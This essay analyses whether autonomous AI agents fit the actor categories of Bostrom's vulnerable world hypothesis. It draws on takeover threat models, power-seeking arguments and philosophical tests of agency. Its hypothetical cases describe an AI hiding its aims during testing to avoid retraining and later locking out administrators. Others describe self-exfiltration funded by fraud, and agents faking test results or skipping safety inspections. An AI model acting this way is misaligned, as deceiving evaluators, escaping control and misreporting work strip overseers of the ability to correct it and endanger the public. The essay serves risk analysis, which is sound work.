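# Autonomous AI Agents and the Actor Categories of the Vulnerable World Hypothesis

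## The four types of vulnerability and the actors each one assumes

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that if technological progress continues under roughly the present political order, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization very likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the hypothesis in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) and sorted the ways it could come true into four types, mostly according to who would do the damage and why. Artificial intelligence has a small part in the paper, always as something people build, use or race to obtain. An AI system that pursues aims nobody intended fits awkwardly into this scheme, because people make it like any other technology but it may behave more like an actor that uses technology.

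### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a large urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of gray, ranging from mixed blessings to moderate harms. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which he attributes to luck rather than care. No one can return a ball to the urn: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." The nearest historical parallel he offers is the European inventions that made ocean crossings and distant conquest possible. They acted as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, although those peoples had not invented them.

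Bostrom uses "technology" in an unusually broad sense. Besides machines and devices, he includes scientific ideas, institutional designs, organizational techniques, ideologies and memes, so long as they serve as effective templates for getting something done. He excludes natural dangers, such as a barrage of meteors, from the hypothesis. Software is plainly a technology under this definition, though it may turn out to be something else as well.

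The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom regards whether this is true as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable, on present evidence, to be at all confident that it is false.

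"Devastation" means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts longer than a decade. Bostrom notes that 15 per cent is more than double the share of humanity that died in the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression fell well short of the economic threshold, since it probably cut world output by no more than 15 per cent, and most of the loss was temporary. The threshold is still far short of extinction. Bostrom chose it by asking how bad the harm must be before people who dislike surveillance or world government might reasonably accept them to avoid it. A stricter version of the hypothesis could be about extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but he does not use it for the main argument.

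The "semi-anarchic default condition" is his name for a world order with three features, all of which he finds in the present one.

- Preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- Global governance is limited. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, least of all where states see vital security interests at stake.
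- Motives are diverse. A large population of actors, both individuals and states, has a "wide and recognizably human distribution of motives". Many of them want money, power, status or comfort. A few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

The phrase "recognizably human" gets little attention in the paper because every actor in it is a person or a group of people. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) noted in a parenthesis in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that categories such as "governance" and "diverse motivations" might have different and rather unclear meanings for lifeforms very different from humans. He was thinking of other civilizations, but the point applies equally to any non-human participant in ours.

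Stabilizing the world against a vulnerability means changing this order enough to keep the vulnerability from ending in catastrophe. Bostrom considers halting technology or altering people's motives and expects little from either. The remaining options are far stronger policing within states and far stronger governance between them, though he grants that both could serve despots. Which of them helps, and how much, depends on the type of vulnerability, so classifying a danger correctly has practical consequences.

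### Type-1: easy nukes

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes civilizational devastation extremely likely. Bostrom's example is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass, rather than needing several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without explaining why, which would spread the secret. If the government banned nuclear physics, displaced students would speculate about the reason, and some would guess correctly. Once cities began to burn, the authorities could seize batteries and ban glassmaking,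 but they would never collect all the materials people already had.

In this scenario, individuals or small groups do the damage, and their motives are rare. Bostrom lists ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen. Nearly everyone who learned the recipe would choose not to use it, but when millions of people can act, a tiny willing fraction is enough to cause the damage.

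In a Type-1 vulnerability, the easier the destructive act is, the less each actor has to destroy to put civilization at risk. With "easy nukes", one person can ruin a city, and hundreds of people acting independently can ruin a civilization. In a variant that Bostrom calls "moderately easy bio-doom", a semi-skilled team of five has to work for a year, but one successful team is enough because a single release of its pathogen kills billions. He doubts that the world would count as vulnerable if the same team's year of work produced only one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. The main remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities is policing close enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack.

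In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom pays little attention to what the members of the apocalyptic residual are like. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize a significant fraction of them. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites an alien fleet to invade Earth. His remedy is deradicalization. That is a sensible addition if the residual consists of people with histories and grievances, but Ćirković never considers that it might contain anything other than people.

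### Type-2a: safe first strike

Civilization can also become more vulnerable when the incentives to cause destruction grow, even if destruction gets no easier. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have the ability to devastate civilization and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, face incentives to use that ability.

Bostrom again starts from nuclear history. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had weapons, above all on submarines, that could survive a surprise attack and be used to retaliate, so striking first gained little. He then imagines that missile submarines are easy to track, that one nuclear explosion destroys other warheads over a much wider radius, and that nobody can reliably detect a launch. Whichever side struck first would then come through relatively unscathed and annihilate the other. Even if neither government wanted a war, each one's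 fear that the other would strike first out of fear would be enough to start one. He adds that the incentive to strike first could be stronger still if aggression also brought gains, for instance because some new technology had made land or raw materials far more valuable.

Type-2a vulnerabilities involve only a few actors, typically states and perhaps some very powerful non-state bodies. Their motives are ordinary, such as security, advantage or reputation, and a single decision by one of them can cause enough harm to pass the threshold of devastation. Better domestic policing does little to prevent this, since the governments themselves are the danger. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control might even make conflict between states worse. Addressing a Type-2a vulnerability requires some authority or arrangement above the states that can hold them to an agreement.

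### Type-2b: worse global warming

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors, none of whom needs to be powerful, each face an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is civilizational devastation. In Bostrom's illustration, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, so the same emissions cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about 3. Fossil fuels might also be more plentiful and clean energy more expensive. People would then cause the devastation together by driving, heating their homes and clearing trees for the same reasons they do now.

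Each actor does an insignificant amount of harm and needs little incentive to do it. Bostrom imagines an action, open to almost everyone, that saves a person some fraction of a year's income but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to persuade that half. Watching individuals closely is usually unnecessary, because the harm builds up slowly, the authorities can penalize offenders afterwards, and it does not matter if a few escape. The difficulty is getting every state to enforce the rules when each would prefer to leave the burden to others.

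Types 2a and 2b share a label because the incentives in both would sway a wide range of normally motivated actors. A handful of nuclear powers would be little cause for alarm if only one in a million of those able to launch a nuclear first strike would ever choose to. In Type-1, by contrast, almost no one is tempted to cause destruction, and the danger comes from the number of people who could.

### Type-0: surprising strangelets

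Bostrom adds Type-0 after the other types to cover accidents. A Type-0 vulnerability exists when a technology "carries a hidden risk" and discovering the technology leads by default to devastation that nobody intended. In his example, a high-energy physics experiment starts a self-sustaining process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter, destroying the planet. Physicists have analyzed this possibility and found its probability negligible, but their analysis could be wrong. Bostrom cites an earlier error, made before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, assuming that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. The yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

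Twelve years earlier, Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations correctly indicated that it would not. Bostrom finds it ambiguous whether the disaster would have been Type-0 if those calculations had been wrong. If the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb program, had known of a 1 per cent chance of ignition but feared that Germany would get the bomb first, they might have gone ahead anyway. The disaster would then belong under Type-2a, because rivalry would have pushed powerful actors into taking the risk. He therefore reserves Type-0 for disasters caused by bad luck rather than failures of coordination.

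The people who run the experiment in a Type-0 scenario are responsible, give the technology an ordinary amount of scrutiny, and expect to do good with it, so their motives don't explain the catastrophe. In a footnote, Bostrom describes Type-0 as the limiting case of Type-1, where no ill-intentioned actors are required.

| Type | Who acts | What moves them | Damage by each actor |
|---|---|---|---|
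| Type-1 | Individuals and small groups in the apocalyptic residual | Rare destructive motives | From one city to all of civilization |
| Type-2a | A few states or comparable powers | Ordinary motives under strong incentives | Enough to devastate civilization, or a serious risk of it |
| Type-2b | A great many ordinary actors | Ordinary motives such as money and convenience | Slight |
| Type-0 | Well-meaning users of a new technology | Expected benefits | Catastrophic and unforeseen |

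The definitions of Types 1, 2a and 2b each name a group of actors and say either how destructive its members' motives are or which incentives they face. The definition of Type-0 refers only to a property of the technology, and almost anyone could be the actor. The common view of the classification as actor-based is therefore accurate for three of the four types. Bostrom's own conclusion leaves out Type-0, mentioning only destruction that has become too easy and bad incentives for a few strong actors or many weak ones. *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), the popular version that Bostrom and van der Merwe wrote for the magazine *Aeon*, also omits it. A danger that fits none of the other three types belongs to Type-0 only if it is a hidden risk that turned out badly.

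### Where AI appears in the 2019 paper

Bostrom mentions AI in several places, mostly briefly. In two of them, AI changes what governments can do to one another. He lists it with biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing and swarms of killer drones as technologies that might one day create a situation like "safe first strike". In a footnote, he adds that advances in AI, remote sensing, drones and delivery systems already threaten to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals.

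The longest passage concerns surveillance. To show what policing strong enough for a Type-1 vulnerability might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI algorithms classify the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects, and relay anything suspicious to a human officer, who decides whether to question the wearer or send a patrol. Other AI tools help human overseers watch the officers. He estimates that the system would cost about 140 dollars per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP. AI is part of the remedy here, and Bostrom and van der Merwe mention it in no other role in the *Aeon* essay.

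Another footnote describes a special case of Type-2a, in which rulers cross the threshold of devastation by killing large parts of their own populations. At present, revolt and economic collapse would usually make this self-defeating. A centralized AI police force that obeyed the rulers and could suppress any resistance, with robots to replace the workers, might weaken these deterrents. Bostrom thinks that in many such futures the rulers would also have less reason to kill, because they would be secure and rich.

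Bostrom comes closest to the subject of autonomous agents in a footnote on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He offers a race to build it as a possible real-world Type-2a vulnerability. Competition could force the leading developer to choose between "launching their own AI before it is safe" and giving up the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. The word "safe" implies that the machine might do great harm once it is running. But the actor with the incentive is the developer, and Bostrom treats the harm as a risk that the developer imposes on everyone else. He does not specify in the footnote whether the machine would cause the harm by malfunctioning or by pursuing some goal.

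No AI acts for ends of its own in any of these passages. Bostrom was familiar with the idea, since he had published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of such systems, in 2014. But the hypothesis is about technology in general, and Nielsen warns in his notes against approaching it mainly through worries about AI. The paper therefore doesn't settle how its actor categories apply to an AI with its own ends.

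### The misaligned AI agent

A misaligned AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps toward aims that its developers and users did not intend. One example would be an agent that manages a company's servers and secretly copies itself elsewhere so that no one can switch it off. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of arguments about how AI could lead to catastrophe, calls a system "strategically aware" if it models the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the wider world. It calls a system "power-seeking misaligned" if, on some inputs, the system seeks power in unintended ways because of problems with its objectives. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the term "state of vulnerability" for the point at which a sufficiently capable system has, or could obtain by itself, enough resources, permissions and access to cause a loss of control once something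 triggers it. This definition locates vulnerability in what a particular AI system can do and obtain, whereas Bostrom locates it in the relation between a technology and the political order around it.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, calls a takeover by a rogue superintelligence the "most discussed instance" of the hypothesis, but does not assign it to any of the four types. He thinks the attention is misplaced because the danger to civilization comes from the power such machines confer, and whether people or runaway machines end up using it is not fundamental. He may well be right about whether there is a danger, but this does not help classify it. Three of the four types differ in who uses the power and why, and their remedies differ accordingly. Police can watch a would-be bomber and a treaty can bind a government, but whether either measure would work on a misaligned agent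 depends on what kind of thing the agent is.

If an autonomous AI agent is a technology, it is a ball from the urn, and its aims are part of the risk, known or hidden, that its makers and users take. If it is an actor, it needs a place among the actors in the table, who all have recognizably human motives. If it is neither, the list of four types is incomplete.

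## Describing the AI scenario before classifying it

The phrase "AI takeover" describes the outcome of a catastrophe but not who made the decisions that led to it, and Bostrom's types depend on those decisions. In his "easy nukes" scenario, one person can build the bomb, choose the target and set it off. An AI catastrophe would usually involve several parties. A developer trains the system, someone deploys it, someone gives it access to accounts and machines, and the system then acts. These parties may have different information and goals.

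Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six premises to connect building such systems to catastrophe. Roughly, they are that (1) powerful planning systems become feasible, (2) there are strong incentives to build them, (3) safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive, (4) some of the unsafe ones seek power over people, (5) humanity as a whole loses power as a result, and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. The second premise concerns companies and governments, while the fourth concerns the AI systems themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one step does not support the whole pathway.

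Even "deployment" covers more than one decision. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in their playbook on loss of control, distinguish the setting in which a system works from its "affordances" (its resources and opportunities for affecting the world) and its "permissions" (its authority to use them). For example, one person may give a system an email account, which is an affordance, and another may authorize it to send messages without approval, which is a permission.

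### Four cases

The four cases below are hypothetical, and they come from no single source. In each, the harm has to reach Bostrom's threshold of devastation.

In Case A, one system hides its aims until it can act on them. A company trains a general-purpose agent to do office work and run computer systems. The agent acquires an aim that nobody intended, and it behaves well in tests because a bad result would lead the company to retrain it. After its release, banks, utilities and ministries run copies of it because it is cheap and reliable. Over several years, their administrators let it approve payments, manage other software and repair its own servers. Once enough of their operations depend on it, the copies lock the administrators out.

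Losing control of an AI system is not in itself devastation in Bostrom's sense. Sienicki and Sienicki count "permanent human disempowerment" as an existential outcome even if people stay alive and prosperous, but such a takeover would fall below Bostrom's threshold. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, mentions that the harm could go further if the system's final goals are ruinous for people, or if it kills or enslaves them to secure its position. In Case A, the system diverts electricity, fuel and factories to its own ends, and world output falls by more than half and stays there.

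In Case B, an agent that manages a developer's servers copies itself to machines the developer does not own. From then on, nobody deploys it or grants it access. The copies earn money through online work and fraud, rent more computing power and make further copies, all to keep running. There is no moment of takeover. Devastation would be a side effect, and would happen if the copies multiplied faster than anyone could remove them, until the payment systems and networks that supply people with food and power stopped working. Ordinary computer crime does far less damage than that, and this last step is the weakest part of Case B.

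Case C is the only case in which a person wants the destruction. A developer publishes a capable model for commercial or scientific reasons. Someone in the apocalyptic residual tells an agent that runs on it to kill as many people as possible, gives it money and accounts, and leaves it to act on its own. The agent works out the means, and the harm reaches the threshold if one of its plans succeeds on a large enough scale. The agent does what its user asked, so it is not misaligned with the user, although the developer intended no such harm. If the user dies or has a change of heart, the agent may carry on until somebody finds and stops it.

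Case D involves millions of agents at thousands of companies, acting without any plan. Each agent has a narrow job and modest access. Some skip a safety inspection, and others record a test as passed when they never ran it, because shortcuts like these scored as well in training as doing the work. Any one shortcut does little harm. Together they could devastate civilization only if many failures happened at once. Sienicki and Sienicki give a reason this might happen, which is that failures can become correlated when essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. Power companies, hospitals and grain shippers might then find in the same bad winter that their unchecked safeguards don't work.

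### How a system comes to have unintended aims

An AI agent gets its aims through training rather than from developers writing them in line by line. The system tries different behaviors, and training strengthens those that score well, which may differ from what the developers wanted. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026), a critic of the wider argument about AI takeover, describes two ways this happens.

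In reward mis-specification, the score itself measures the wrong thing. Researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. In goal misgeneralization, the system does well in training, but the aim it has learned produces the wrong behavior in new surroundings. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned to seek the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

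Tests may not reveal the problem. Thorstad acknowledges that developers find advanced systems hard to interpret, and that a system bent on disempowering people would have little reason to announce its plans. He still doubts that training will produce aims as bad as Case A requires. Many of the known examples of training going wrong involve very simple systems, and he expects broad training to narrow the range of mistakes, much as it does in humans. He also asked GPT-4o, a language model, what it would do as a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested giving every living human tumors to speed up the research, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

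His point about wide training has some force. The conversation is weaker evidence, because Case A assumes a system that knows which answer people want to hear and gives it, so an honest system and a deceptive one would reply alike. Experiments that give agents long tasks and a chance to misbehave are more informative. In any event, Case D requires only mild, undetected errors, which Thorstad accepts are likely.

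### Why many aims would favor power

The argument that an AI system with an odd aim could be dangerous depends on the claim that systems with very different aims would want some of the same things. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

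*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) divides the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate goals help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, a system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to sell shoes would both benefit from having more computers and from not being switched off.

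Tarsney makes this more exact. Suppose nobody knows what an agent wants. He represents its goals by a randomly generated utility function, *u*, which gives every possible outcome a value between 0 and 1, and he assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. Each position the agent might occupy offers a set of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about from there. If position 2 offers every lottery that position 1 offers, and others besides, then for any *u*:

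best expected utility from position 2 ≥ best expected utility from position 1

The best item in a set is at least as good as the best item in any part of it, so an agent with unknown goals is at least as likely to choose the position with more power.

But often neither set contains the other. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent content with every outcome but one would prefer the first position, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that values only one outcome would prefer the second, which gives it an expected utility of 1/4 instead of 1/9. Tarsney concludes that in such situations nobody can predict the agent's choice without knowing something about its goals.

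Thorstad objects that an agent will not necessarily seek power just because power is useful to it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on the much stronger premise that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems establish it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that an existential catastrophe would greatly hinder many final goals.

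Tarsney had already replied to an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism. He argued that absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, has the highest possible expected utility whatever the agent's goals, and that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Most utility maximizers with a good chance of getting it would be tempted, unless they expected to do very well without it or the attempt would greatly set back their goals. He acknowledges that the theory predicts little in a world of many strong rivals, where nobody can hope for such power. He also does not argue that the goals of real systems will resemble random ones, so developers might still train in an aversion to seizing power.

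This dispute matters most for Case A, which requires a system that would rather control everyone than carry on as before and has a realistic chance of succeeding. Case B requires only that the copies want to keep running and to acquire the means. Thorstad disputes a claim about permanent disempowerment, and Bostrom's threshold is lower, so Case B could still hold even if Thorstad is right. In Case C a person supplies the destructive aim, and in Case D no agent needs to seek power.

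### Five questions to ask of every case

Before assigning a case to a type, a classifier has to answer five questions.

1. What did the humans know? If the risk was hidden from them, the case may be Type-0. If they recognized a serious risk and went ahead, something else needs to explain why.
2. What did they want? Money and security are ordinary motives, whereas a wish for mass destruction places a person in the apocalyptic residual.
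3. Could they have coordinated, and would it have changed their decision? If it would have, the case is not Type-0 as Bostrom defines it.
4. Did the system's own aims select the harmful act? Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", and either could cause a loss of control. A system that cuts off a city's electricity because of a faulty sensor reading has not pursued anything by doing so.
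5. Would the system have worked around an obstacle? A malfunction does not look for another route when someone blocks it.

Applying Bostrom's definitions requires answering only the questions about people. The two questions about the system are relevant to whether it counts as an actor, but settling that requires fuller tests.

| Question | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
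| What did the humans know? | Such systems might hide their aims, but nobody knew that this one did | An agent might copy itself | The user knew the plan; the developer knew that misuse was possible | Agents sometimes cut corners |
| What did they want? | Profit and useful work | Profit and useful work | The user wanted destruction; the developer did not | Cheap, quick work |
| Could they have coordinated? | Yes, on delaying release | Yes, on security and on closing servers | Developers could have; the user would have refused | Yes, on standards and inspections |
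| Did the system's aims select the harmful act? | Yes | They selected the copying, but not the devastation | They selected the means to the user's end | They selected each shortcut, but not the total |
| Would it have worked around an obstacle? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps on its own task, but not to protect the total |

### Classifying Case A twice

Suppose the company in Case A was racing a rival and released its agent knowing that tests could not rule out hidden aims. If we classify the case by the decision to release the agent, it is Type-2a. The actor is the company, its motives are ordinary, and its incentive comes from the kind of race Bostrom describes in his footnote on superintelligence. The remedy would be an agreement that binds every developer to wait.

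The case looks different when judged by its final act, in which the copies lock out the administrators and divert the electricity. By then the company is no longer deciding anything. If the system is an actor, it has an aim that hardly any human shares and no regard for the people who die. Of the actors in Bostrom's scheme, it most resembles a member of the apocalyptic residual, which points to Type-1, though the resemblance may be superficial. The remedy would be to watch the system closely and intercept it, and an agreement among developers would come too late. The years in between even look like Type-2b, since many administrators each granted a little more access for convenience.

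All of these descriptions can be accurate, because they describe different steps. It is a mistake to treat one of them as a description of the whole case, and a worse one to combine the motive at launch with the act at the end. Doing so invents a company that wanted profit and chose to cut off the world's electricity.

One way to choose a single step is to look for the main contributor. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, observe that accidents typically combine errors at several levels, from weak regulation to careless operators, but that most have one main contributor, where prevention should concentrate. For a crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars, they recommend improving the software's ability to recognize pedestrians. That advice suits a fault that engineers can repair, but the system in Case A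 would resist repair, so the launch may be the best place to intervene even if the system is the main contributor.

Bostrom did not face this difficulty because, in his main examples, a human always makes the last decision before the harm: to set off the bomb, order the first strike, burn the fuel or start the experiment. He classifies "easy nukes" by the motives of the people who would destroy cities, not those of Szilard, who made the discovery. Classified the same way, Case A would depend on the motives of whoever decided last, not the company's. The last decision-maker would be an administrator who granted access if only humans can decide, or the system if it can decide too.

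## Deciding whether an AI system counts as an actor

The system in Case A can have made the last decision before the harm only if it can make decisions. Bostrom never defines "actor", but his types imply what an actor must be like. In Type-1, a member of the apocalyptic residual could choose not to build the bomb but builds it. In Types 2a and 2b, actors face incentives, which matter only if the actors can respond to them. An actor therefore needs options, motives that explain which option it takes, and some sensitivity to the consequences of its choice.

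Sensitivity to consequences is broader than fear of punishment. The threat of execution may not deter someone who wants to destroy a city and expects to die doing it, but that person would still switch to a different bomb design after learning that the first could not explode.

An AI system does not have to be conscious or a legal person to count as an actor. Bostrom's population includes actors "at both the individual and state level", and a state has no feelings of its own, though its citizens do. Al-Qaeda is not a legal person, yet Bostrom thinks it would probably have used nuclear or biological weapons if it had obtained them.

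A skeptic could reply that states are actors only in a manner of speaking. *Groups as fictional agents* describes views on which a group's beliefs and desires just reflect those of its members, so "Moscow fears an attack" means that certain officials fear one. On these views, the only actors in Bostrom's scheme are people, so it offers no precedent for a non-human actor.

The philosopher Christian List thinks that some groups really are agents. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he argues that we have provisional grounds for believing something has a property if we cannot explain its behavior without attributing that property to it. Physicists believe in gravity for the same reason. Theories of international relations, for example, treat states as rational players, and scholars often model the Cold War as a game between two of them. By contrast, the pedestrians on a street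 at a given moment are not an agent, because treating them as one explains nothing.

Even if the skeptics are right that a state is only shorthand for its members, their argument does not apply to AI systems, which have no members. As List points out, people make up a group, but they only cause an AI system to exist.

### Predicting behavior from goals

The best-known test of agency comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking the "intentional stance" toward something means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do what they give it reason to do. Dennett, as quoted by List, counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional system. A volcano doesn't qualify, because we predict it using physics and attributing beliefs and desires to it wouldn't improve our predictions.

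The intentional stance adds little to our predictions about a thermostat set to 20 degrees. Saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder predicts the same behavior as saying that its switch closes below 20 degrees. The stance helps much more with a state, because nobody could predict a government's next move from the physics of its officials. Current AI agents are closer to the state. If someone asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, an observer who knows the goal can predict that the agent will read the error message, open the relevant file, attempt a repair and run the tests again. The observer could not hope to predict this from the billions of numbers in the agent's neural network.

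The predictions also have to hold across many situations, and the evidence that they do is mixed. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) cites work arguing that language models' stated beliefs are inconsistent with their actions, and that their beliefs, expressed as probabilities, violate the rules of probability. Such a system may be hard to predict across several tasks even if it is easy to predict within one.

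Under Dennett's test, a system is an agent if an observer can successfully predict its behavior by treating it as one. List treats that success only as evidence of agency. He holds that an agent must have internal states that represent how things are, other states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to get some meets all three conditions. List developed these conditions with Philip Pettit in their work on groups, and he thinks sophisticated AI systems meet them too.

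A thermostat might also qualify on a generous reading. Its sensor represents the temperature, its dial represents a target, and it turns on the furnace when the two differ. *Instrumental Robots* notes that the conditions are easy to meet, and argues that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, probably meets them because its internal states track the board and the moves that lead to victory. List accepts that agents range from simple to complex, and suggests that some weaker AI systems are better viewed as advanced tools.

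The case is stronger for language agents, which are programs that run a language model repeatedly and keep a written record of observations, goals and plans. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that such systems can have beliefs and desires under a wide range of philosophical accounts. One possible exception is the view that beliefs must play the same role as the states that scientific psychology finds in people. Language agents may not meet that requirement because their inner workings are so different from ours.

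None of this shows directly that a system has options. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that explaining an agent's behavior by its goals already assumes that it has options, since the explanation is that the agent could have done several things and chose one. He adds that the agent's mental states must make the difference to what it does. For example, a committee member who raises an arm because of an intention to vote yes would do so again with the same intention in similar circumstances, but not without that intention. A coding agent usually passes a similar check, since it does something else if the user assigns a different goal and still repairs the program if the user rewords the request.

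### Acting unprompted and adapting

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, proposed three criteria for agency. A system is interactive if it changes state in response to a stimulus, autonomous if it can change state without one, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. None of the criteria refers to beliefs or desires. Whether a system meets them depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer has chosen to describe.

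An ordinary thermostat is only interactive. A learning thermostat, which warms the house before its owners come home and revises the schedule as their habits change, seems to meet all three criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. An engineer looking at its software might not call it adaptable, because the learning program itself never changes. A state meets all three, since it can respond to attacks, start wars without provocation and amend its own constitution. An AI agent also answers messages, keeps working without new instructions, and changes its methods after noting what failed. But it is not adaptable if it is described by its network's numerical weights, which usually stay fixed after training.

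These criteria are too generous for the present purpose. They do not require aims, and Bostrom's types distinguish actors largely by what they want.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, avoid a single threshold. They grade systems on seven capacities:

1. representing the environment, the system's own state and its possible behaviors
2. having goals and directing resources toward them
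3. assigning expected values to possible behaviors
4. choosing and starting a behavior
5. planning and self-monitoring
6. learning when results differ from expectations
7. doing all of this more or less independently

A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks for dust has enough of them to count as a modest agent, and so does a sponge larva, which swims toward light and finds a place on the reef to settle. Current AI agents rank higher because they form plans and choose intermediate goals, but Chai and Railton note that people still set most of the agents' final goals.

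Other philosophers have proposed similar profiles. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), Dung uses goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and argue that systems with different profiles need different kinds of oversight.

Grading agency suits the four cases because they require different amounts of it. An agent in Case D only has to choose a shortcut on one task, while the system in Case A has to keep the same aim for years and plan around the people who could remove it.

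### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers the test that best matches what Bostrom's types require. It proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it is not an agent by this test because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit does qualify, since it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

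Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

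If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right.

If the experimenters now usually put the cheese on the left, so that *q* = 0.1, and repeat the trial until the mouse has had time to learn, the mouse switches to the left, because choosing the right gives it only a 0.30 chance of reaching the cheese. If they instead leave the cheese mostly on the right and make the ice worse, so that the mouse slips three times out of four, it does best by setting off to the left, since it will usually slide to the right. A clockwork mouse that always turned right would do just as well as the real one in the original trial, but it would not adjust to either change.

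Two more experiments test why the mouse adjusts its behavior. In the first, the experimenters hand out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants only cheese stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that reaching a particular square mattered only as a way to get cheese. In the second, they restore the original rule but put the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses. Its choice no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so it stops adjusting to where the cheese is. If it kept adjusting, something other than the consequences of its choice would have to explain its behavior. Kenton and colleagues turn these checks into algorithms and prove that the algorithms correctly identify decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally.

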